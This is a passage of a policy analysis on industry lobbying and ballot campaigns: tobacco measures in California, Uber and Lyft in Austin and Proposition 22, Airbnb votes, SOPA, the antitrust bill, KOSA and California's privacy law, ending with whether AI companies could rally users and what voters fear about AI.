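### Taking local rules away from local voters

Health groups had more success in cities and counties. By 1994 about 300 local laws in California restricted smoking. Fighting each law would have been slow, but a single state law could preempt them all, and the industry had more allies in the state capital.

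In 1993 the State Assembly passed such a bill, AB 996, by 42 votes to 34. Members who voted for it had received an average of $22,970 from the industry since 1976, compared with $5,693 for those who voted against it. The bill died in a Senate committee, so Philip Morris and other companies put nearly the same text to voters as Proposition 188. The proposition lost in every county and won a majority in only one Assembly district.

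Aguinaga and colleagues compared each member's vote with the result in that member's district, and found that 41 voted against their constituents' view and 35 with it. Few comparisons test the idea of quiet politics so directly. Of the legislators who voted, 55% supported the proposal, but after a public campaign only 29% of voters did. The donations may have gone to members who already agreed with the industry, which would explain the difference between the two groups of legislators but not why the Assembly as a whole was so far from the public.

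Health groups also used preemption. Most of them supported California's smoke-free workplace law, AB 13, which overrode local rules. They reasoned that towns would have nothing to add to a complete ban. Tobacco interests then tried nine times to repeal or delay the part that covered bars, and failed each time (UCSF 1999).

Preemptive laws elsewhere lasted. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (2012) examined the situation at the end of 2001, when many states still preempted local smoking rules and none had a comprehensive smoke-free law. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (2025) finds that some states still bar towns from going further than state law, three decades after Proposition 188. It also notes that states have often adopted tobacco rules only after a critical mass of their communities had. Preemption therefore removes both existing local laws and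 the local trials that might have led to a state law.

The industry could also recover some of its losses at the polls through the legislature. Proposition 99 reserved 20% of its revenue for anti-smoking education and 5% for research. By 1994 legislators had voted to move $307 million of that money into medical services. Doctors led the lobbying for these transfers, and the Tobacco Institute claimed not to care how the state spent the money. But Philip Morris's filings show that it lobbied on the 1994 bill, which passed the Assembly by 72 to 3. Health groups sued, and a judge ruled that the state had illegally diverted $128 million.

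Influence in the legislature was also cheap. Between 2007 and 2013 the industry spent about $18 million on lobbying, candidates and political committees in California, well under half of what it cost to defeat Proposition 29. None of the seven bills to raise the cigarette tax in roughly that period passed the legislature. Health groups kept turning to ballot measures, despite the expense, because they could win there.

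### What weakened the industry

Lawsuits did more damage than any election. Through the 1980s the companies routinely denied that nicotine was addictive. A Tobacco Institute memo explains why: it calls addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". A company could hardly defend smoking as a free choice if smokers were addicted. In October 1997, after unprecedented legal losses and a collapse in public opinion, Philip Morris told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive under some definitions. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* draws this history from Philip Morris's own documents.

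Publicity about the states' lawsuits also helped pass tobacco taxes in the 1990s, a Ballotpedia researcher told Pew Charitable Trusts. As the publicity faded, voters paid more attention to the details of each tax, such as who would get the money. The industry wanted this shift and benefited from it, since public attention hurt the industry only when voters focused on its conduct. The shift may help explain why Proposition 10 passed in 1998 and Propositions 86 and 29 later failed.

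Smokers also became a smaller share of the electorate. In California, 22.7% of adults smoked in 1988, more than twice the share in 2016. *Cigarette purchasing behaviors and financial burden of cigarette spending* found that the proportion of households in its sample buying cigarettes fell from 10.6% in 2016 to 4.2% in 2022. Proposition 99 probably contributed to the early decline by raising prices and funding anti-smoking campaigns, so this victory for health groups made later ones easier. Smoking was also falling nationally, so the tax does not explain all of California's decline.

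Meanwhile the industry's opponents became organised. *Tobacco War*, a history of the California campaigns, describes a small group of activists in the early 1970s whose idea that people should not have to breathe other people's smoke seemed bizarre. By 2016 their successors had hospitals, unions and a billionaire on their side, and the industry lost even though it had $71 million to spend against them.

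All this took decades. Proposition 99 came 24 years after the surgeon general's report, and the settlement with the states came 34 years after it. The Justice Department sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, and in 2006 a federal judge ordered them to admit in advertisements that they had deceived the public. Those ads first appeared on television in November 2017, more than 50 years after the surgeon general's report, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

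Tobacco companies gained from delay even when they eventually lost. Glantz estimated that Proposition 56 would reduce the industry's sales by $250 million a year. If Proposition 86 would have reduced them by about as much, the industry preserved roughly $2.5 billion in sales over ten years by spending $114 million to defeat the taxes proposed in 2006 and 2012. California also suspends a law when a referendum against it qualifies for the ballot, so the referendum that became Proposition 31 let companies keep selling flavoured tobacco for about two years before voters upheld the ban.

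## Why did gig companies win Proposition 22 after losing in Austin?

Ride-hailing companies have an easier task with voters than tobacco companies had, because many voters use and like their service, while most did not use tobacco. Even so, Uber and Lyft lost a vote in Austin, Texas, in May 2016 over background checks for drivers. In November 2020, they and three delivery companies won a vote in California on Proposition 22, which let them keep treating drivers as independent contractors instead of employees. The home-rental company Airbnb has also had mixed results, winning a vote in San Francisco in 2015 and losing one in Jersey City, New Jersey, in 2019.

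| Vote | What the companies wanted | Companies' side | Other side | Companies' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2015 | To stop tighter limits on short-term rentals | About $8 million | Under $1 million | 55% |
| Austin, 2016 | To repeal fingerprint checks for drivers | $8.7 million | $132,000 | 44% |
| Jersey City, 2019 | To overturn new limits on short-term rentals | About $4 million | About $1 million | About 30% |
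| California, 2020 | To exempt app companies from an employment law | $202.9 million | $19.7 million | 58.6% |

The companies had their largest financial advantage in Austin, where they lost. Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball* cites filings that imply the companies outspent their opponents there by 66 to one. In California, the ratio was ten to one, based on the figures in Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020).

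### Austin

In December 2015 Austin's city council voted 9 to 2 to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers, a rule that taxi companies already followed. *Disrupting Democracy* (Claypool, 2016), a Public Citizen report, describes how Uber fought the rule. Before the vote, Uber ran television ads in which it pleaded with the city not to take Uber away. It also added an option to its app for booking a horse and buggy, and named the option after Ann Kitchen, the council member who was the rule's main author. After the council voted, a committee funded largely by Uber and Lyft paid people to gather the 25,000 signatures needed to put the rule to voters as Proposition 1.

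The most that anyone had spent on an Austin campaign before then was $1.2 million, for a mayoral race. A reporter for The Daily Dot received 14 mailers, along with text messages and almost daily phone calls. According to Neeley, the Texas director of the free-market think tank R Street, opponents ended up talking almost entirely about the companies' money rather than the policy. Neeley had no obvious reason to flatter the fingerprint rule's defenders, since he thought the rule had no plausible rationale. Even the deputy outreach director of the companies' campaign told The Texas Tribune (2016) that the $8 million "would have easily paid for" the fingerprint checks, while arguing that the checks were flawed for other reasons.

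The companies also said they would leave if they lost, but Neeley reports that neither the government nor the public seemed to believe them. The mayor spoke of a compromise, Kitchen said nobody was asking the companies to leave, and Uber was already operating in Houston, which also required fingerprints. A voter could therefore reject Proposition 1 and expect to keep the service. But both companies stopped operating in Austin two days after the vote.

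The ballot wording probably hurt the companies in Austin. The council wrote that the measure would "repeal and prohibit required fingerprinting". It also listed less popular consequences, such as ending a ban on picking up passengers in a traffic lane. The Austin Chronicle's *Dueling Ballots* (2016) prints the council's text beside the companies' version. An Uber supporter asked the Texas Supreme Court to order different wording, but the court refused.

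The Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016) reports that only about 17% of eligible voters took part in the Austin election. Local elections in May tend to attract older and more politically engaged voters, who are probably less likely to hail rides by phone. Neeley says that many of the voters who received the ads did not know the service. The companies spent more than $200 per vote won in Austin, compared with about $20 in California.

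A year later, Uber and Lyft got what they wanted without a public vote. In May 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed a state law that preempted city rules on ride-hailing, and both companies returned to Austin. KUT's *Uber And Lyft Return After Abbott Gives Green Light* (2017) notes that Abbott singled out Austin's rules at the signing and called them "heavy-handed". Tobacco companies had earlier tried to use state law to preempt local smoking laws in California, with less success.

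### California

Proposition 22 was also an attempt to undo a law. In September 2019 California enacted AB 5, which made it much harder for companies to classify workers as contractors. Unlike employees, contractors generally have no right to benefits such as a minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance. The companies kept treating drivers as contractors after the law took effect, and the state sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020. Courthouse News reports that a judge ordered them in August to reclassify their drivers and that an appeals court upheld the order on 22 October, 12 days before the vote.

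The court order made the companies' threat to leave more believable than it had been in Austin. They had said in August that they might shut down in California, and voters could see that a judge had told them to change their business. Uber forecast that complying with AB 5 would raise fares by 25% to 111%, depending on the part of the state, according to the news site IVN. Uber's estimate was self-interested, but many voters would have expected some increase, since employees cost more than contractors. The companies also sent riders messages supporting the measure through their apps, according to The Counter's *Prop 22 passes in California*.

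Proposition 22 partly reversed the No side's usual advantage on ballot measures. The measure would change the law, but rejecting it risked changing the service, so voters who wanted the apps to keep working the same way had a reason to vote Yes.

The polls fit this explanation. In September, 39% of likely voters supported the measure, 36% opposed it and 25% were undecided, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stoking of Pre-Uber ‘Dark Ages’ Drives California Ballot Message*. KQED's *Measure Pushed by Uber, Lyft Falling Short of Passage, Poll Says* reports that by late October 46% supported it and 42% opposed it. The final No vote was 41.4%, so nearly all the voters still undecided in October appear to have chosen Yes. The poll may also have missed some existing support.

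The money could have decided the result. Yes won by 2.9 million votes, according to the certified count in Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)*, so the measure would have failed if about 1.47 million of its supporters had voted No. The campaign needed to change one vote for every $138 it spent to win over that many people. That is more than twice the estimated $54 a vote for the tobacco industry's 2012 campaign, but less than the $200 that Sides and colleagues estimate for a Senate election.

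Ballot wording does not explain why the companies won in California and lost in Austin. California's official title described the measure as exempting them from providing employee benefits to certain drivers. They challenged that wording in court too, and lost. There is no good way to separate the pandemic's effect from everything else, because no other state held a similar vote in a normal year. Demand for rides had collapsed, which should have made Uber less important to many voters, but people stuck at home relied more on deliveries. High unemployment also made the warning that drivers would lose work more persuasive.

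### What Yes voters thought they were doing

In Austin the companies asked voters to remove a safety rule and offered little in return. Proposition 22 included benefits for drivers, such as earnings of at least 120% of the local minimum wage and 30 cents a mile for expenses. In the state's official voter guide (California Secretary of State, 2020), the campaign claimed that drivers supported independence by four to one. Opponents used the same guide to accuse billion-dollar companies of writing their own exemption from the law.

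The pay guarantee was less generous than it sounded. KQED points out that it covered only "engaged" time, which runs from accepting a job to completing it. California's minimum wage for large employers was $14 in 2021, so the guarantee of 120 percent came to $16.80 per engaged hour. A driver who spent 40 minutes of an hour on jobs and 20 minutes waiting would be guaranteed $11.20, plus a mileage payment meant to cover the cost of running the car. Economists working for the two sides disagreed about how long drivers wait and what their cars cost to run, and so about whether drivers would earn more or less than the minimum wage.

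Capitol Weekly's *An early-voting survey of the ballot propositions* asked early voters in California what they meant by their vote on Proposition 22. Among Yes voters, 53% said they were ensuring that companies like Uber and DoorDash could continue, and 40% said they were ensuring that the companies' workers could earn a livable wage. Among No voters, 78% also said they were voting for livable wages.

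If that 40% held for all Yes voters, about four million people supported the measure for the sake of drivers' pay. The measure would have failed if 37% of those people had voted No. The companies did not necessarily trick them, since a voter could reasonably believe that a modest guarantee was better for drivers than a law that might eliminate many of their jobs. The survey offered only two reasons, left out people who could not remember how they had voted, and reached an unusually Democratic group of early voters.

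After the election the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) argued in court that the measure had "grossly deceived the voters". The Washington Post quoted some Californians who regretted voting Yes because they had thought it would give drivers new benefits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute favours deregulation, but its *California App Drivers Seem Happy that Proposition 22 Passed* fairly calls this evidence anecdotal. The Capitol Weekly survey is better evidence that the two sides' similar messages confused voters. At the very least, the companies persuaded many people who cared about drivers' pay that a Yes vote would help.

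Most drivers could not easily speak for themselves. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2017), a study of how Uber had avoided labour regulation, explains this as a version of Olson's collective action problem. Drivers rarely meet, many soon quit, and some depend on the work while others drive a few hours a week. When drivers tried to strike by turning off the app, fares rose and drew other drivers back to work. Unions, lawyers and Uber therefore spoke for drivers, each with its own interests. Uber could organise drivers against a regulation by letting them sign a petition in the app. Many drivers did want Uber to keep operating, but the app did not offer them a petition for higher pay.

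### Customers as political allies

Culpepper's earlier work on quiet politics found that business does best when voters aren't paying attention. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) argue that companies like Uber and Amazon can be an exception. Millions of people use these services every day, depend on them and like them. Politicians hesitate to regulate such a company because they expect its customers to blame them for any inconvenience, even if the company never spends money on an election. Such a company may prefer a public fight because it expects to win.

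They argue that the alliance breaks down in two situations. In one, customers learn that the company's interests conflict with their own, as when Facebook users discovered in 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. In the other, people start to think as citizens instead of consumers. Danish unions got people to do this by arguing that Uber drivers were evading the taxes that paid for the welfare state. The unions hired a comic actor to play a driver called Poul Uberman in videos where his mother-in-law and colleagues explained the harm to him. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

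Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, put more weight on organised interests. In their account, Uber first ignored the existing taxi rules, then got cities and states to write separate rules that suited it. Taxi companies fought back, while customers and drivers mostly got involved when one side mobilised them. This makes public support for Uber look less spontaneous than Culpepper and Thelen suggest, though Uber could not have mobilised customers who did not value the service.

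Proposition 22 fits both accounts. The 53% of Yes voters who wanted the services to continue behaved like loyal customers. The 40% who wanted better pay for drivers were thinking as citizens, and the companies won them over by presenting themselves as the drivers' defenders. In an interview with Good Authority shortly before the vote, Thelen said that American unions were too weak to counter this kind of campaign the way Danish unions had. American unions raised most of the $19.7 million spent against Proposition 22, but the companies could buy far more ads.

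Austin is harder for the theory to explain. Uber's riders there were local voters, the company mobilised them, and it still lost. Culpepper and Thelen could reply that the campaign's size and the threat to leave made people think as citizens about who should write the city's laws. Neeley's account of the campaign supports this. But the theory can explain any defeat this way afterwards, so it needs evidence of how voters saw the issue before the vote. Low turnout and the widespread belief that Uber would stay may be enough to explain the result in Austin.

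### Airbnb

Culpepper and Thelen think Airbnb has weaker allies than Uber because its guests usually vote somewhere else. A San Francisco resident who uses Airbnb in Lisbon has little reason to want tourists in the flat upstairs. Hosts vote locally, but there are far fewer of them.

San Francisco's Proposition F would have limited every short-term rental to 75 nights a year and let neighbours sue hosts who broke the rules. The local hotel workers' union was the main funder of the campaign for it. Airbnb spent about $8 million, organised its hosts and defeated the measure with 55% of the vote. The city's existing law on short-term rentals probably helped Airbnb, because voters who favoured some regulation could still think this measure went too far.

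Jersey City's council passed limits on short-term rentals, and Airbnb then collected signatures to force a vote on them. The rules barred tenants from hosting and limited rentals to 60 nights a year when the owner was not living on the property. The main hotel workers' union in neighbouring New York led the campaign for the rules, and the mayor supported them. Airbnb spent about four times as much as the rules' supporters but lost the vote by more than two to one.

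Airbnb was asking for a No vote both times, so the usual advantage of the No side cannot explain the difference. Local politics seems more important, since Jersey City's mayor and council defended rules they had just written. Hotel unions had a concentrated interest in both cities, because fewer hotel guests mean fewer hotel jobs. Culpepper and Thelen describe a $3 million campaign against Airbnb in New York that united hotel unions and hotel owners with tenants and campaigners for affordable housing. The gig companies' opponents in Austin had no such sponsor and won with $132,000 raised in about 500 contributions, so a rich ally evidently isn't essential.

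Airbnb's victory in San Francisco did not last. The city soon made the company responsible for checking that its hosts had registered, and thousands of listings disappeared at the January 2018 deadline.

### After Proposition 22

Proposition 22 has lasted much better. A lower court struck it down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in July 2024. The unions had argued that the measure unlawfully limited the legislature's power over compensation for injured workers. The court held that voters could make such rules by initiative.

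The companies' opponents had more success on union rights. Proposition 22 required a seven-eighths majority of the legislature for most amendments and counted collective bargaining laws as amendments. The appeals court removed that restriction on bargaining laws. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise and bargain while remaining contractors, starting in 2026. In exchange, the state reduced the insurance Uber and Lyft must carry for accidents caused by uninsured drivers. The SEIU supported the deal, and the companies did not fight it.

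Collier and colleagues record that in 2016 Lorena Gonzalez, the assemblywoman who later wrote AB 5, drafted a bill to give contractors bargaining rights but withdrew it before introduction because unions could not agree on an approach. Legislation granting those rights took nine years to pass, and drivers still lack most of the rights that AB 5 would have given them.

In Massachusetts, the companies tried to put a similar measure on the 2024 ballot while the attorney general was suing them over drivers' status. Uber and Lyft settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $175 million, guarantee drivers $32.50 per engaged hour and drop the ballot measure, while drivers remained contractors. In November, about 54% of voters approved a separate, union-backed measure that gave drivers the right to bargain.

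The settlement guaranteed nearly twice as much per engaged hour as Proposition 22 had in 2021. Some of the gap reflects inflation, and living costs in Massachusetts are high, but the lawsuit probably gave the state more bargaining power than California's unions had in 2020. The companies made concessions on pay and unions but kept drivers from becoming employees, which mattered most to their business.

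### Could AI companies call on their users?

More than a billion people use AI, far more than used Uber in 2020. Most of them cannot vote in the United States, but those who can live in every state, so AI companies don't share Airbnb's problem of having customers in the wrong place. Some users are strongly attached to the product. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained.

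But these users have little reason to oppose a typical AI safety law. Uber's riders risked losing the service or paying much more for it. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe probably won't notice a law that requires its developer to test models, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A developer could threaten to withdraw from a state, but its customers could switch to a rival that stayed. Austin residents were arranging rides through a Facebook group almost as soon as Uber and Lyft left. The threat would be stronger if all the leading companies made it together, or if the law itself took something away from users, for example by banning chatbots from giving medical advice.

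In the earlier example of a House member facing a primary with 60,000 voters, supporting a bill the industry opposed would lose her 600 votes on average. If 30,000 of those voters used a chatbot and the industry convinced 2% of them that she was trying to take it away, she would lose another 600. Supporting the bill would then be better for her only if more than 2% of voters, instead of 1%, would desert her for siding with the industry. If the industry convinced only one user in a thousand, she would lose just 30 more votes.

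Job losses would make it harder for AI companies to keep their users as allies. Uber could tell riders that a Yes vote would protect both their service and the drivers' work. An AI company cannot credibly say this to people whose jobs its product is replacing, many of whom will be its customers. People who use a chatbot at work every day may know better than anyone how much of their job it could do. AI companies might still find sympathetic allies, such as small businesses that could not afford to hire the staff an AI system replaces. Unions could appeal to users as workers and taxpayers, as they did in Denmark.

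It is hard to say how much such appeals would matter. Culpepper and Thelen cite an experiment in Japan in which prompting people to think as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%. An effect of that size could decide a close vote on AI, but would not help a company win if voters were already heavily against it.

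## How did earlier technology lobbying fare once the public noticed?

Uber and Airbnb fought over ballot measures, which end in a public vote on a fixed date. A bill in Congress can go two years without a vote and then expire, so a company that wants no new law often only needs to delay it. In 2012, public attention stopped two anti-piracy bills that technology companies opposed, and in 2018 it helped pass a California privacy law. Despite public attention, two popular federal bills have not yet passed Congress.

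| Fight | What it would do | Money | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piracy bills SOPA and PIPA, 2011–12 | Cut off foreign websites accused of piracy | Rich industries on both sides | Very high for a few days | Leaders shelved both bills |
| California privacy law, 2018 | Let people see and delete the data companies hold on them | About $3 million for a ballot measure, at least $1 million against | Raised by a Facebook scandal | Passed unanimously within a week |
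| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2021–22 | Stop the largest platforms favouring their own products | $130 million in ads against, $2 million for | High in swing states, mostly through the industry's own ads | No floor vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2022 onwards | Make platforms take reasonable care to protect minors | Meta spent about $24 million on all its federal lobbying in 2024 | High | Passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024, then stalled in the House |

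The advertising figures for the antitrust bill include spending on a companion bill about app stores.

### The piracy bills

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let the Justice Department seek court orders requiring internet providers to block foreign websites accused of piracy and payment companies to stop dealing with them. Film studios, record labels and the US Chamber of Commerce supported the bills. Google, Facebook and many smaller sites opposed them, so this was a fight between two concentrated interests. Google nearly doubled its federal lobbying in 2011, to about $9.7 million across all issues.

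The studios were winning until the public noticed. PIPA had cleared its committee without dissent, and Senate leaders had scheduled a vote for 24 January 2012. On 18 January the English Wikipedia blacked out its pages for a day, and Google put a black bar over its logo and linked to a petition. Seven million people signed it, and eight million used Wikipedia to look up their representatives. The news organisation ProPublica counted 80 supporters and 31 opponents in Congress before the blackout, and 65 supporters and 101 opponents a day later. By 20 January leaders in both chambers had shelved the bills.

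The blackout is probably the clearest case of voters' attention overturning a lobbying success, and the platforms spent very little on it because they already had the audience. But the bills were already in trouble. Engineers had warned that blocking sites in this way could make the internet less secure, the White House had objected, and the sponsors had agreed to drop that provision days before the blackout. The protesters also had the easier task, since they only needed Congress to do nothing.

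### The antitrust bill

Ten years later the platforms were the ones trying to stop a popular bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. It could have changed how Google displays its maps, or how prominently Amazon shows its own-brand goods. The bill came out of an 18-month House investigation, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6.

The Los Angeles Times' *How big tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022) draws on 45 interviews to describe the campaign against the antitrust bill. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and their trade groups spent more than $100 million on lobbying in two years, on top of the $130 million in ads. They outspent the bill's supporters on advertising by 65 to one, almost the same ratio as when Uber and Lyft lost in Austin. Unlike in Austin, where residents could vote on the question themselves, the bill's supporters needed the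 Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to schedule a vote.

Many of the ads ran in states with close Senate races and implied that Democrats could lose their majority by supporting the bill. Two Democrats in such races, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Mark Kelly of Arizona, urged Senate leaders to delay the vote until after the election. Democratic operatives told TIME that Schumer was afraid the companies would spend money against vulnerable members. After the November election, when Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia faced a runoff, the head of an industry-backed group openly threatened to run ads attacking him over antitrust, according to *Big Tech’s Lobbyists Threatening Schumer’s Senate Majority* (2022), a press release from Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the companies.

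Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) report in *Big tech spent $95 million* that lobbyists were also trying to delay a vote until the session ended, because Republicans would probably win the House and their leaders there opposed the bill. Congress adjourned in December without voting on it. It did pass three narrower antitrust measures, which gave regulators more money but did not restrict the platforms' conduct.

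### The Kids Online Safety Act

Protecting children online is a very popular cause. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give platforms a legal "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it in July 2024, and a House committee later approved a weaker version. House leaders never brought that version to the floor, and Speaker Mike Johnson said he was worried about free speech. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

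The House finally acted on 29 June 2026, passing the KIDS Act, a package containing its own version of KOSA, by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the package replaced the duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies" on a shorter list of harms. Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of KOSA's sponsors, had already called a revised House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

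In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA with the duty of care, along with rules for children's use of AI chatbots. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn. If they do not pass the same text by 3 January 2027, KOSA's sponsors will have to start again.

The delay also made the bill useful for bargaining. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June the White House was offering to help pass KOSA if Congress would block state AI laws. A popular bill that has waited for years can attract votes to an unpopular one, so the AI industry stood to gain from KOSA even without opposing it.

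### How a popular bill fails without losing a vote

A federal bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then an agreement between the chambers on one text, then the president. If each of these six steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the bill would have a 53% chance of becoming law. Opponents who cut the chance at one step to 30% would reduce the overall chance to 18%. They can choose the step where the person in charge is most sympathetic to them, and if the bill hasn't passed when the two-year Congress ends, its sponsors have to start over.

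Either chamber of Congress can block a bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that a bill on AI-generated sexual images passed the Senate in January 2026 but was still waiting for the House in mid-November. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop police from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it, according to the campaign group Demand Progress (2025).

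Delay also protects individual legislators. The House member in the earlier example would lose 1,800 of her 60,000 primary voters by voting with the industry on a salient issue. If she instead privately asked her party's leaders to keep the bill off the floor, and they did, perhaps one voter in 2,000 would find out, and she would lose 30 votes. Even a weak threat from a super PAC would then outweigh the public's anger. TIME's sources said that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, would not hold a House vote on the antitrust bill before the Senate acted because she did not want to put her members, especially Californians, through a difficult vote for nothing.

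Even voters who follow the bill will struggle to find someone to punish. Only New Yorkers could vote against Schumer, and only one Louisiana district can vote against Johnson. Representative Ken Buck, a Republican sponsor of the antitrust bill, complained to TIME that leaders in the two chambers "point the finger at each other". Wide concern about technology companies did little to change this, because few people chose a senator because of it. A technology lobbyist told Edgerton and Birnbaum that before an election senators would focus on issues popular with voters, and that regulating technology was not one of them. The lobbyist had an interest in saying so, but senators seem to have agreed.

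When members of Congress have to vote in public, they rarely side with the industry on an issue the public cares about. Only three senators opposed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2024, and only one voted to keep a ban on state AI laws in 2025. These votes may overstate real support for regulation, since a senator can safely vote for a bill that the House is likely to stop.

### Did the bills have the votes?

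The companies say the bills failed because they were badly written. Don't Break What Works (2022), an industry campaign, said the antitrust bill's sponsors had failed to fix problems with privacy, security and content moderation, and had never secured the 60 votes they needed. The second claim is plausible. Axios' *Congress' push to regulate Big Tech is fizzling out* (2022) cites a Washington Post count that fell short of 60. Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, the main sponsors, said they had the votes. Grassley counted more than 20 Republicans, which would have made more than 70 votes with all 50 Democrats, but some of those Republicans later dropped out.

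There was also a real disagreement about speech. Four Democrats feared that the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech and misinformation, and asked for changes. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill lost Democratic votes without those changes but would have lost Republican votes with them. Some of the academics who had raised the problem had received money from Google, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that they were wrong. Klobuchar's office says it made more than 150 changes, though some colleagues found the office inflexible.

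Fear of the ads' effect on that year's election cannot explain every senator's objections. Hassan and Kelly, who asked for delay, were defending close seats. But Patrick Leahy, who was retiring, also pressed for changes, as did Chris Coons and Jon Ossoff, who would not face voters until 2026. Ordinary lobbying or honest doubt more likely explains these three senators' objections, many of which the companies had raised first.

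The ads therefore probably explain much of the delay before November 2022, but less of the failure to hold a vote afterwards. After Warnock won his runoff on 6 December, Schumer had about two weeks in which no vulnerable Democrat faced an election, and he still said he lacked the votes. Without a floor vote in the summer, nobody can say how many of those votes were lost because of the lobbying.

Lobbying is less clearly to blame for KOSA's troubles. The bill's critics include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also fought SOPA. Writing for the group, McKinney (2026) argues in *The House Passed The KIDS Act* that the House package seeks to control people's browsing and private messages. One of the group's analysts wrote that platforms would end up checking everyone's age through driving licences or facial scans to avoid being sued. These objections also apply to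 the Senate's bill, and people can hold them without siding with Meta.

But they do not fully explain why no bill has become law in almost five years. Large majorities in both chambers have voted for some version, so a compromise should be possible. While the two chambers argue over how strict to be, the current law stays in force, and it suits the companies better than either version.

### Why California acted within a week

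In 2017 California assemblyman Ed Chau introduced a bill, AB 375, to limit what internet providers could do with their customers' data. Internet providers and large platforms lobbied against it, and the state Senate ended the year without voting on it. In June 2018 Chau replaced the text with a much broader privacy law covering most large companies. Both houses passed it with no votes against, and the governor signed it on 28 June, a week after the new text appeared.

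The main difference was Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had spent about $3 million on a privacy measure for the November ballot and collected over 600,000 signatures, far more than he needed. He offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June, the last day he could do so. He is another rich exception to Olson's logic. He spent not much more than supporters of the antitrust bill in Congress later spent on ads, but his money gave him a route to a public vote that no committee could block.

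Because of the ballot measure, voters would decide the issue if legislators did nothing. Suppose the companies expected the measure to cost them $1 billion and the compromise law to cost $500 million, and a $100 million campaign would give them an even chance of defeating the measure. Fighting the measure would cost them $600 million on average, so they should accept the law. Without the measure, they could block the same law by paying only for lobbyists.

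The compromise also gave the companies better terms. Mactaggart's measure would have let people sue over many kinds of violation, while the law let them sue only over data breaches. Legislators could amend the law by an ordinary vote, which they generally cannot do to a measure that voters have passed. The companies' trade group disliked the law but chose not to obstruct it because it thought the measure was worse.

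Publicity also helped the measure. Facebook and four other companies had each given $200,000 to the campaign against it, but Facebook stopped funding the campaign soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. The scandal cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress held hearings on it and passed no privacy law that year. The companies spent 2019 lobbying to narrow California's law before it took effect. Mactaggart went back to the ballot in 2020 with a stronger version, which 56% of voters approved.

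Only about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot, and there is no federal equivalent. The nearest substitute in Congress is to add a measure to a bill that leaders have to schedule, such as the annual spending or defence bill, but leaders also control what goes into those bills. The antitrust bill's sponsors tried and failed to add it to the spending bill in December 2022. Mollenkamp reports that by November 2026 senators had put a measure letting more victims of child abuse sue online platforms into an amendment to the defence bill. Senator Richard Durbin, who co-wrote the measure, was a few weeks from retirement and was urging Congress to pass it before the session ended.

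## How much do voters fear AI, and do they vote on it?

Congress was able to let popular technology bills expire partly because few people chose a senator based on them. AI safety laws may be just as easy to stall if voters fear AI but vote on other issues.

### What people fear

Gallup found that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Gallup asked only about workers' own jobs, so the figure probably misses many people who expect AI to hurt employment in general.

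Opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, is much more common. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites an October CNBC poll in which 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one. In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), University of Massachusetts researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults, which found 65% opposed to data centres in their communities.

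This opposition seems to have grown quickly. Fortune (2025) cited a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. The drop to 13% in CNBC's poll overstates the change, because the two polls used different wording and about a quarter of CNBC's respondents took neither side. Polls by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC show the trend in a related fear more reliably. The share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

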